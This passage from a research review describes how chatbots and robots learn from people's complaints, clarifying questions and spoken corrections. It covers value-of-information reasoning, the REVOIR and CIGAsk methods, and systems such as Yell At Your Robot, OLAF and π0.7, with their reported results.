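More surprisingly, written complaints helped least, and a simple good/bad mark did better. A complaint contains more information than a mark, so the difference must come from how the models used it. Xu and colleagues used the 2019 method for complaints, which trains the model to predict them. They used DIRECTOR, the most successful of three methods, for the marks. DIRECTOR adds a second output to the model, which estimates whether each possible next word belongs in a good reply, and combines this estimate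 with the usual word probabilities. The marks therefore steered every word the chatbot wrote, while the complaints influenced it only indirectly. The group did not rule out that a better method would get more from complaints.

### Turning complaints into corrections

In a follow-up published two months later, *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) kept the earlier study's complaints but only a fifth of its ratings and corrections, because real users rarely supply those. People talking to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot, rated only 5% to 6% of its messages. With so little data, training BlenderBot 2 to predict complaints made its replies less like those people had written.

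The researchers instead trained a second model, the reply corrector, on 1,376 corrections that people had written and on cases where the chatbot had recovered by itself in the next turn. The corrector reads the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint, and writes 60 possible replacements. A satisfaction classifier picks the best, and the chatbot trains on it as if a person had written it. Some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", show that a reply was bad but not what would have been better, so the researchers kept only the 62% of cases that looked correctable.

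This raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies from 33.2% to 41.9%, compared with 39.4% for training on the written corrections alone. Adding DIRECTOR raised the share to 45.5%, close to the 47.0% that the earlier study achieved with five times as many marks and corrections.

The method needs to identify bad replies, and the evidence that it can do so is weaker. On the workers' conversations, the classifier was about 75% accurate when it saw only the chatbot's reply and about 95% accurate when it also saw the person's next message. But the workers had to explain every bad reply. On conversations with BlenderBot 3, where nobody had to explain anything, the next message raised accuracy only from 57% to 60%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

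### Forward prediction with language models

Forward prediction has since come back as an addition to reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues trained a language model on the answers it had revised after a larger model's critiques, and also tried having it predict the critiques. Predicting the critiques gave 88.0% accuracy on the puzzles about who is lying, about eight points higher than training on the revised answers, and 56.7% on competition mathematics, about two points higher. In story writing, training on the revised answers worked better.

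Their explanation resembles the one for the text-only result of 2016. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to get any reliable guidance from rewards, but each failed attempt comes with a critique. A model that can predict critiques can also criticise its own answers without a teacher, although the improvement levelled off after a few rounds. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses the same approach to teach a model to correct itself. The teacher in that study has information that the model lacks, and the model has to predict the critique from the mistake alone.

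In both cases the critic comments on every answer and stays on the subject. Users do neither, which is the main difficulty for current methods that train language models on users' follow-up messages.

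## When to ask and what to ask

An agent can learn from replies to its mistakes, but it can avoid some of those mistakes by asking first. The answer then addresses exactly what it was unsure about. CraftAssist's dialogue stack let the assistant ask which cube a player meant by "destroy the red cube", but gave it no way to judge whether the question was worth the player's time. The assistant needs to judge this because always asking would soon annoy the player, but never asking would sometimes lead it to destroy the wrong cube.

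### The value of a question

Decision theory has a standard measure for this choice, called the value of information. It compares what the agent can expect if it asks with what it can expect if it acts now:

net value of asking = expected utility after the best response to each possible answer − expected utility of acting now − cost of asking

Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person. The first term averages over the possible answers, weighting each by how likely it is.

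Suppose there are two red cubes. Destroying the right one is worth +1, destroying the wrong one is worth −2, and the player's answers are always correct. If the assistant is 60% confident in its guess, acting now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2. If it asks first, it will destroy the right cube and get +1, which is 1.2 more, so asking is better if the question itself lowers utility by less than 1.2.

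| Confidence in the best guess | Expected utility of acting now | Expected utility after asking | Asking pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 1 | 0.03 |

The limit is three times the chance of being wrong, because a mistake lowers the utility from +1 to −2. If the assistant may also leave both cubes alone, for a utility of 0, then at 60% confidence doing so is better than guessing, and the limit drops from 1.2 to 1.

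The calculation is reliable only if the assistant's confidence is accurate. An assistant that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will skip questions worth asking. This is a real danger, since the self-feeding chatbot of 2019 was often confident when it was wrong.

### Informative questions that change nothing

Many systems choose questions by a simpler measure, information gain, which is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty. They usually measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible meanings. If the agent assigns two cubes probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.47 bits. A reliable answer to "which cube?" reduces the entropy to zero, so the information gain equals the initial entropy in both cases.

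Information gain doesn't account for the stakes. At 90% confidence, the question gains 0.47 bits whether the wrong cube is worth −2 or −200, but its value before any penalty for asking is 0.3 in the first case and 20.1 in the second. Information gain can also be higher for questions that don't help with the task. Suppose the player has one of four equally likely reasons for wanting the cube gone, and none of them helps identify the cube. Asking for the reason would gain 2 bits, twice as much as asking "which cube?", but the assistant would still have to guess the cube. A question is useful for a decision only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does.

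*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of a question equals its information gain if asking carries no penalty and the agent's only goal is to put as much probability as possible on the person's true intent. Information gain is therefore the right measure when understanding the person is a goal in itself, but not when the agent has a particular job to do.

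### Estimating the value during a conversation

With two cubes the agent can list every possibility. With an open request in English it can't, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model estimate each quantity in the formula. Their agent, REVOIR, needs no training. In the question-answering version, each turn goes like this:

1. The model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to sum to 1, serve as probabilities.
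2. It drafts an answer and scores how well that answer would serve the user under each hypothesis. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the answer, is the value of acting now.
3. It drafts five questions. For each one, it imagines the user's reply under every hypothesis, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. It asks the best question if the expected result, minus the cost of the exchange, beats acting now. Otherwise it gives its answer.

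The penalty depends on message length. In one setting, agent messages of up to 100 words and user messages of up to 50 carry no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A language model played the user. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. A second language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Where the table gives two figures, they are for the smallest and largest word limits.

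| Method | Questions per task | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Information gain minus cost | 2.0 / 9.1 | 0.526 / 0.536 |
| Prompt the model to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 / 5.6 | 0.537 / 0.553 |
| Answer with the correct answer in view | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's advantage in correctness is only a point or two on a 100-point scale. Its main benefit is that it asks far fewer questions than information gain to reach about the same correctness. It needs more computation to do this. Even with the smallest word limit, it used about 10,600 tokens per task, compared with 2,600 for the prompted model.

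REVOIR can also account for the fact that users may correct a wrong answer without being asked, which makes acting another way to get information. When the simulated user could do this, REVOIR with the largest word limit asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections per task, compared with 5.6 questions before, and its answers improved slightly. The information-gain version went from 9.1 questions to 10.2 questions and corrections combined. In Minecraft, where a player can undo a misplaced roof in a second, acting first and waiting for a correction will often be better than asking.

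The benefits were larger in a simulated kitchen where the agent had to cook while respecting hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of the preferences of users it had no information about. This was roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but REVOIR asked only an eleventh as many questions. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44%.

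More reasoning did not make ordinary models better at asking. When GPT-5.4-mini was prompted to choose between asking and answering, it asked very few questions if its reasoning effort was set above low. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to one reading of the question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the choice by listing who played Santa in every version, and its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. The scoring did not penalise length, but such an answer is often a sensible alternative to a question when the person only wants information. It does not work for actions, because an assistant that is unsure which of two cubes to destroy can't cover both readings by destroying both.

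### Training models to ask

A model can also be trained to ask good questions without estimating values at every turn. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), from the Facebook group that developed forward prediction, was an early study of this approach. Its learner answered questions about films and could ask its teacher for help when it did not understand the wording, did not know which facts to use, or lacked a fact. In one version, each question carried a penalty, so the learner had to discover by trial and error when help was worth the penalty.

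Current methods do the same with language models and face a credit assignment problem. If a model asks two questions and then answers correctly, the final reward does not show which question helped, if either did. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses this with CIGAsk, which adds two signals to the reward for a correct answer.

One signal scores each question by what its reply contributed. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in its input and once with the reply deleted:

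credit = log (probability with the reply ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. If the model asks which year and the reply raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.2 to 0.6, the credit is log 3, or about 1.1. CIGAsk multiplies this credit by 0.3 and adds it to the reward. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user only repeats the request, the credit is close to zero.

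The other signal depends on whether the model asks at all, and uses labels that mark which requests are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing for not asking about a clear request, so it can't earn a bonus simply by never asking.

Li, Wu and Meng trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about financial reports. GPT-4o simulated the user. They measured answer quality with an F1 score for word overlap with the correct answer.

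| Method | Answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 31.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt the model to choose | 48.1 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Train on example conversations | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without credit per question | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus for when to ask | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
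| CIGAsk without either | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The prompted model asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. The bonus had the largest effect on when the model asked, while the credit per question mainly improved the answers it gave afterwards. But reinforcement learning without either signal accounted for ten points of the improvement over the example conversations.

CIGAsk asks about 26% of clear requests (last column), and only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. In 1,000 requests, it would ask about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. With a different model, Gemma-2-9B, the same method asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, with almost the same answer quality (77.4), so the over-asking is not inherent to the method. The labels are another weak point, since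 people often disagree about what is unclear, as the IGLU annotators did.

### Asking in the middle of a task

An agent that uses tools often finds out that something is missing only when a tool call fails. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to watch an agent and decide after each tool call whether to ask the user a question. Its reward is how much the exchange raises the log-probability of the user's true goal, averaged over the words of that goal. Not asking earns zero, so a question that only adds clutter earns less than not asking.

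They tested it on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, after making the customers' requests vague. The agent was Qwen3-8B.

| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the exchange only | 12.8% | 2.4 |
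| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but with the full request from the start | 18.0% | 0 |

The clarifier recovered nearly all the performance lost to vague requests, but that loss was small. Even with the full request, the agent failed 82% of the time, for reasons that no question could fix. Stronger agents tended to benefit more. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 33.3% to 39.7%. The average over five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 0.3 extra steps per task. The airline half of the test has only 50 tasks, so one task moves that score by two points. When the researchers forced the clarifier to ask more, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, probably because long exchanges distracted the agent.

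The two projects got different results when the model in training estimated the probabilities for its own reward. Deng and colleagues report steady progress. When Li, Wu and Meng used the model in training instead of their frozen copy, answer quality fell from 79.5 to 60.7. They attribute the drop to the standard for a good question shifting as the model changes. The tasks and models differ too much to tell which finding is more general.

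*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) splits the problem between two models. A controller decides whether to ask, and a separately trained question model decides what to ask. Each task is a question about a photograph that can't be answered from the photograph alone, such as whether it is legal to drive in the left lane when nothing in the picture shows the country. Training rewards the question model for questions that are brief, name the kind of fact that is missing, don't repeat the user's question, resemble a question a person wrote, and draw a reply that changes the final answer.

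On a dataset that neither model had trained on, the larger version of the system answered 34.5% of questions correctly. The same underlying model got 8.3% when prompted to decide for itself whether to ask, and 20.5% when it always asked. If the controller had always chosen correctly when to ask, the system would have reached 41.8%, still less than half. Most of the benefit came from the first question. Rewarding changed answers is a weakness of the method, since a reply can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Human raters nevertheless judged the trained model's questions good 87.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the prompted model's.

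### Simulated users and real ones

All of these systems were trained or tested with a language model in place of the user. This user simulator typically has a description of the hidden intent and replies to every question, however many the agent asks. The way it replies can affect what the agent learns. Deng and colleagues found that they needed a strict simulator, which reveals a detail only in reply to a specific question, because a more helpful one would reveal the whole goal in reply to any question. An unreliable simulator can leave good questions unrewarded. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o with a model of 3 billion parameters, its replies matched the hidden intent in only one of the eight cases they checked, and the trained model asked for clarification on 46.2% of ambiguous requests instead of 87.3%. Cao and colleagues did not give their simulator the hidden context. It made up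 a plausible reply from the photograph, and that reply may not match the situation that the correct answer assumes.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in τ-Bench tasks, and concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for human users. In a smaller check, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulator had rejected, so a simulator may make further questions look more necessary than they are.

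Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) ran the best test with real people in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and trained a model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of missing details that the model included in its final description. With the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78.2% and the untrained one 27.7%. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so training improved the model's questions, not its guessing.

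Seventy-six people then used both models to recreate photographs with an image generator. They wrote a request, answered up to 15 questions and stopped whenever they liked.

| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

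The skill carried over from simulated users to people, who got better results in less time. The similarity scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms, and the study did not measure whether people were happier with the pictures. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone with a vague idea for a picture may not know the answer to a detailed question.

The simulation was less successful at predicting patience. Pranav M R and colleagues trained another version on simulated users who might stop at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask its most important questions first. It did no better with impatient simulated users than the version trained on patient ones. Real people also stopped earlier with the better model, a pattern the random stopping rule could not reproduce. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough.

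### Patience and wrong answers

People's willingness to answer depends heavily on how much effort a question takes. In the image study, people answered a median of three questions per picture. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 21 paid workers answered a median of 12 questions for each product they were trying to find, but each answer took only about five seconds. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found averages of 11 to 21 questions. Most participants continued until they reached the product, though some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) reports that users of a web search engine were more likely to engage with specific questions. A fixed penalty per question, as in the cube example, is therefore a rough approximation.

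People also give wrong answers. In the product-search experiment that found 11 to 21 questions, 12% to 17% of answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. In the study with 21 workers, only 1.5% of answers were wrong and another 3.5% were "not sure", so the error rate varies a lot between settings.

Errors of this size matter most when the assistant is already fairly confident. Suppose the player names the right cube 85% of the time. At 60% confidence, the assistant should follow the answer, and the value of asking falls from 1.2 to 0.75. At 90% confidence, the assistant's own guess is more reliable than the answer. Even if the player names the other cube, the original guess still has a 61% chance of being right. The assistant would therefore act the same way whatever the player replied, so asking is worth nothing unless it can hold back or ask again. Nguyen-Hien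 and colleagues tested a milder problem, in which a simulated user met a fifth of the questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR kept its advantage, but such replies are easy to recognise, unlike confident wrong answers.

### A side effect of being asked

Asking questions has drawbacks besides taking time and annoying people. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people planned everyday decisions with an assistant, such as buying a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw one correct plan and two that broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling the installation in two weeks.

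People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood than those who had not. They also spent less time reading each plan (55 seconds, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty plans unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). Some of the extra acceptance may have been reasonable, because their plans followed the preferences they had just given, while the other group's plans contained randomly chosen options. But the questions seem to have drawn attention away from mistakes. When the fault was in a part of the plan that a question had covered, people accepted the plan 60% of the time and pointed out the fault 23% of the time. When it was in the part with no question, they accepted the plan 43% of the time and pointed out the fault 37% of the time.

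The formula for the value of a question assumes that the person behaves the same way after being asked. If being asked makes people check less, they will miss some mistakes they would otherwise have caught. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered questions wrote fewer requests for changes, which matters even more for an agent that learns from corrections.

### Keeping the answer

The calculations so far count only what an answer is worth for the current task. The same is true of REVOIR, CIGAsk and the other trained models. Training changes how they ask, but they don't keep what a user tells them after the task ends. Some agents do keep answers. Vocal Sandbox stores them as functions, and the self-feeding chatbot trained on them.

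An answer can be worth much more if the agent remembers it. At 90% confidence, asking about the red cube is worth 0.3, so the agent should not ask if the penalty for a question is 0.5. If the same doubt will come up in two later requests and the answer settles those too, the question is worth 0.9 and the agent should ask. An agent with a memory should therefore ask a new user more questions and ask fewer as it learns about them. Users' preferences often recur across requests, even in a long tail where tasks rarely repeat.

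This also changes which question is best. "Do you always mean the nearest one?" asks for a rule the agent can reuse, while "Which cube?" only identifies one cube. A question about the player's reasons may help with a later request even if it doesn't help with the current decision. Information about other people can help too. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR descriptions of earlier users' kitchen preferences, it satisfied 56.0% of a new user's preferences instead of 49.5%. But an agent that keeps answers also keeps the wrong ones. If a player names the wrong cube, the mistake affects one request, but if the player confirms a wrong rule, the agent may pick the wrong cube on every request until somebody notices.

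## Correcting a robot in words while it works

When an agent goes ahead without asking, the person may have to interrupt, as the player did in the imagined Minecraft dialogue with "wait, stop, make every other block red". A robot may hear the interruption while its arm is moving, or after it has put something in the wrong place. It has to recognise the remark as a correction and work out which part of the task it refers to. It then has to stop or undo what it has begun, and decide whether the change applies only this time or also in future.

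### Stopping and undoing

Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Do this instead*, built a system for people who correct their own instructions, for example after naming the wrong desk. It handles a correction in five steps:

1. It looks for one of 11 phrases, such as "actually", "sorry", "no" or "I mean", at the start or end of a sentence. It also checks that the sentence resembles the person's previous one, which rules out "Wait for me to give you the block".
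2. It works out what to replace. In "actually, use the Beta desk", the parser labels the desk as a location, so it takes the place of the location in "retrieve the block from the Alpha desk". If the correction could apply to several earlier actions, the system starts with the most recent.
3. It halts the current action.
4. It compares the facts that are now true with those the new goal requires, and makes it a goal to reverse any that conflict.
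5. It plans the new task from there.

Without a phrase like "actually", a robot would treat "pick up a box from the blue table" as a second job.

In one demonstration, a robot arm was packing a meal of soda, fries and chicken. After it had put the soda on the plate, the operator asked for peaches, cereal and milk instead. The fact `on(plate, soda)` conflicted with the new goal, so the planner first received the goal `not(on(plate, soda))`. The arm took the soda off and then packed the new meal. In another run, the operator swapped grapes for fries when the arm had only got as far as the peanut butter, which was in both versions of the meal, so there was nothing to undo. The method assumes that actions are reversible, so it can't recover from an action such as breaking a glass.

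A correction during an ordinary task changes only the current job. If the person is teaching a procedure, the system leaves the wrong step out of the version it stores. Thierauf and colleagues had not solved the case where a correction during teaching also requires the robot to undo something. It is then unclear which actions belong in the stored procedure.

Thirty people read short instructions with corrections and clicked on a picture to show what they would do. Their choices matched the system's interpretations in 997 of 1,080 cases. Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for relative movements such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead", where the listener has to cancel the first movement before making the second. The system also misses changes that a correction only implies. If someone says to use the hammer on a screw and then "actually, use the screwdriver", the robot should turn the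 screw instead of hitting it, but the system replaces only the tool.

### Overriding a command

Many corrections concern fine movements, such as when a gripper is slightly too far to the right. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for these corrections that has two policies. Every four seconds, the high-level policy looks at recent camera images and issues a command in English, such as "pick up the sponge". The low-level policy uses that command, the current images and the robot's joint positions to move the two arms.

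Because the policies communicate in English, a person can take over from the high-level one:

1. The person says "stop" and then a correction, such as "move to the left".
2. The low-level policy carries out the person's words in place of the high-level policy's command.
3. The system stores the words with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption, to allow for the person's reaction time.
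4. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy on its original data plus the stored corrections. The low-level policy stays as it was.

After retraining, the high-level policy is more likely to issue the command a person would have given in that situation. The procedure is a version of DAgger, an established method in which a robot acts, an expert supplies the right actions for the situations it encounters, and the robot trains on those actions. DAgger normally needs an expert who can specify motor movements, but in this version the expert only has to talk.

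The researchers tested the system on three tasks. In the table, a segment is a stretch of robot activity with one command attached. Success rates are given for successive stages of each task, and gains are given as ranges across those stages, in percentage points.

| Task | Original segments | Correction segments | Success before | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
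| Packing one, two and three objects into a small bag | 41,517 | 2,028 | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Scooping one, two and three ingredients into a bag | 7,008 | 292 | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Picking up a plate and sponge, then wiping off sweets | 3,236 | 348 | 85%, 60% | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The last column shows results for the robot working alone. Before retraining, it never packed all three objects. Afterward, it did so in between 20% and 45% of attempts. Each test had 20 attempts, so a single attempt changes the success rate by five percentage points. The corrections contained only 4% to 11% as many segments as the original data. The original data already included corrective commands, but the high-level policy rarely used them before retraining. Afterward, it would issue "open the gripper wider" before trying a grasp again.

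The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research. But they had also recorded the training demonstrations, steering the robot's arms and naming each movement aloud, so they probably knew which words would work. When they made a mistake while recording, they pressed a pedal before narrating the recovery, and the researchers removed the movements that led up to the recovery. Otherwise the robot might have learned to make the mistake as well as to fix it.

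The robot still failed often when a person corrected it live, even though that person is close to the best high-level policy it could have. Retraining alone achieved much of the gain that live correction did. Shi and colleagues concluded that further progress would have to come from the low-level policy, which their method does not change.

### Rewriting the robot's last movements

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, had already tried changing the movements themselves. Their system, OLAF, has a single policy that turns camera images into arm movements. The policy does not take commands, so a correction cannot steer it on the spot and has to work through retraining:

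1. A person watching the robot stops it and types what it should have done.
2. GPT-4 receives the correction, the positions of the arm and objects as numbers, and a list of small movements. It picks the movement that best fits the correction.
3. OLAF adds this movement to the robot's recorded actions just before the stop. People take one or two seconds to react, so the mistake probably lies in that stretch.
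4. The policy trains on the edited recordings together with the original demonstrations.

In a sample prompt, the gripper is at (21, 3, 90), a metal nut is at (−11, 13, 83), and the person has told the robot to aim at the nut. The options include steps of 20 units in either direction along each axis. The gripper has to move −32, 10 and −7 units along the three axes to reach the nut, so a step of −20 along the first axis brings it closest.

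The policy learns the new movement together with the camera images, so the correction "move left" should make the robot move left only when the scene looks as it did when the robot made the mistake.

The table gives success rates on four simulated tasks after training on 50 demonstrations and 100 further recordings. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

| What GPT-4 used to edit the recordings | Placing a can | Threading | Nut on a rod | Coffee machine | Average |
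|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 73.6% | 53.3% | 41.0% | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| The task and positions, but no correction | 81.3% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 45.3% | 55.4% |
| Short corrections ("Move closer to the cup") | 82.6% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% | 57.4% |
| Corrections with directions | 84.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% | 51.0% | 63.8% |

Over half of the improvement did not depend on the person's words. GPT-4 could often work out a better movement from the positions alone, and the stop had already shown when the robot went wrong, much as a signal of disapproval would. Short corrections added only two points, while corrections that included directions added more than eight.

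OLAF raised a real robot arm's success rate from 35.3% to 73.5% on one task of putting away groceries and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another. In those tests, the person could also take over the controls and show the robot how to recover. In simulation, adding OLAF to the best existing method for learning from such takeovers raised average success only from 87.4% to 88.3%. Verbal correction is therefore most useful when nobody can take over the controls. OLAF also needs a numerical description of the scene and a prompt written for each task, which would be a burden if most tasks are rare.

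### "A bit slower"

People often describe how a movement should change without saying what the new movement is. They might ask for it to be a bit slower, or farther from the stove. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, represent both movements and phrases as vectors. They train on pairs of movements, A and B, with a phrase describing how B differs from A, and minimise

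loss = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)).

Here φ_A and φ_B are the vectors for the movements, ψ is the vector for the phrase, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when ψ points in the direction from A to B, so training makes the vector for "move faster" point from slow movements towards fast ones. On new pairs in two simulators, the phrase's vector pointed the right way 84.9% and 82.9% of the time.

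The robot can use this in two ways. It can look for a recorded movement that differs from the current one in the direction of the phrase, but this method keeps no memory of earlier requests and can alternate between a few good movements without reaching the best one. Or it can learn a reward function, which keeps the person's preferences for later. Each phrase then counts as evidence that the person prefers the current movement with the requested change, φ + ψ, to the current movement, φ.

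A correction is also evidence that the person prefers the requested change to the others they could have asked for. Someone who asks the robot to stay farther from the stove probably cares more about that than about speed. SHRDLURN's pragmatic listener used the same kind of reasoning about what a player could have said instead.

Ten people taught a robot arm how to pick up a spoon near a pan, both by typing phrases and by choosing the better of two movements. Each answer took 11.3% less time with phrases, including the typing, because people had only one movement to watch. They rated phrases 23.9% higher overall, although eight people found choosing convenient, compared with six for phrases.

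The method handles only objects and qualities that appeared in its training pairs, and cannot interpret a vague warning like "Be careful around that stove." It may also respond in nearly the same way to "a bit slower" and "much slower", because training pushes all phrase vectors towards the same length and the search for a better movement compares only their directions.

The people in this study commented after each movement had finished. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built BRIDGE, a system for robots that give physical assistance, which lets users change the position, speed or force of the planned motion by speaking during the movement. A language model interprets the request using the plan and the conversation so far, and the robot either confirms the change or asks a clarifying question.

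### Coaching newer robots

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from the company Physical Intelligence. People can coach it through tasks for which the company collected no robot data, such as toasting a bagel or cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer.

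A person talks the robot through cooking a sweet potato with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Asking only for a cooked sweet potato does not work, because the task has many stages and can take five minutes. The company's earlier models did very poorly under the same coaching. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy that issues the instructions itself. On five tasks, the robot working alone performed about as well as it did with a live coach, and nobody had to steer it through a demonstration.

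This applies the approach of *Yell At Your Robot* to new tasks, and Lucy Xiaoyang Shi worked on both projects. The evidence is mostly about how well the robot follows a coach, and less about how well it recovers from a mistake after someone objects. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training and 60% to 80% of the time on new ones. The researchers say they cannot be certain which tasks are really new because there is so much training data.

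### When no skill matches the words

A spoken correction works only if the robot already has a skill that matches it. If the low-level policy has never learned to twist a lid, telling the robot to twist achieves nothing. Shi and colleagues dealt with this by watching the robot fail and noting the corrections they wished they could give. They then recorded demonstrations of the movements these corrections called for and used the corrections as labels, so a person still had to steer the arms.

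In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the problem goes beyond missing skills. They collected failed attempts by five vision-language-action models at simple tasks in a simulator, such as putting a carrot on a plate. A language model watched a video of each failure and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked 50 of these corrections and found that 44 fitted what had gone wrong. They then reran each failed attempt in three ways: with no correction but a new random seed, with the correction, and with a version of the correction that gave the opposite advice.

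| Models | Failures | Success on plain retry | With correction | With opposite advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two models designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The plain retry had an advantage because the corrected runs reused the random seed that had already led to failure. The comparison with opposite advice is fairer, and no model did clearly better with the right correction than with the wrong one. In another test, a second model watched the robot and stepped in whenever it detected a failure. Average success was about one point lower than with no help. When the second model gave instructions continuously, success fell by 13 points for the general models and 17 for the others.

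Park and colleagues suspect that robot models follow corrections poorly because of their training data. A typical recording has one sentence, such as "put the carrot on the plate", to describe everything from the first reach to the final release. A model can learn from this which task to do, but not how words should change a movement. The researchers kept the recordings and wrote new descriptions for each part. Models trained on these moved in the direction a correction specified about 84% of the time, compared with 53% for the original models and 50% by chance, but they did not consistently complete more tasks. In a harder test, the instructions contained information the robot needed, such as which way to go round a transparent barrier, and no model followed them reliably.

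*π0.7*, which was not in this study, also learned from recordings with a separate description for each part. This may help explain why people can coach it. Its coaching instructions also mostly name the next step, while Park and colleagues' corrections describe how to perform a step, which seems harder for these models. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) similarly trains the low-level policy to follow a much wider range of commands. A high-level model can then choose how detailed each command should be, and the robots generalised better as a result.

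Pictures can give a robot some of the detail that spoken or written instructions leave out. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle, so π0.7 can also work from a generated image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. These images were critical when Ai and colleagues asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, a task its training data had shown only in reverse.

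## Rounds of play, retraining and redeployment

In *Yell At Your Robot*, researchers collected people's spoken corrections and then retrained the robot on them. An agent with many users can go through this process again and again. A deployment round is one cycle of it:

1. Developers release the agent.
2. They record what people and the agent say and do.
3. They select the recordings worth learning from, or have someone label them.
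4. They retrain the agent on this data.
5. They release the new version and start again.

Several rounds of data collection can work better than one large collection, because an improved agent makes different mistakes and old recordings become less relevant. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CharacterFlywheel* with AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained the same model twice, once on conversations with its latest version and once on conversations with older versions. Among people who used the characters, engagement was 10.6% higher with the model trained on recent conversations.

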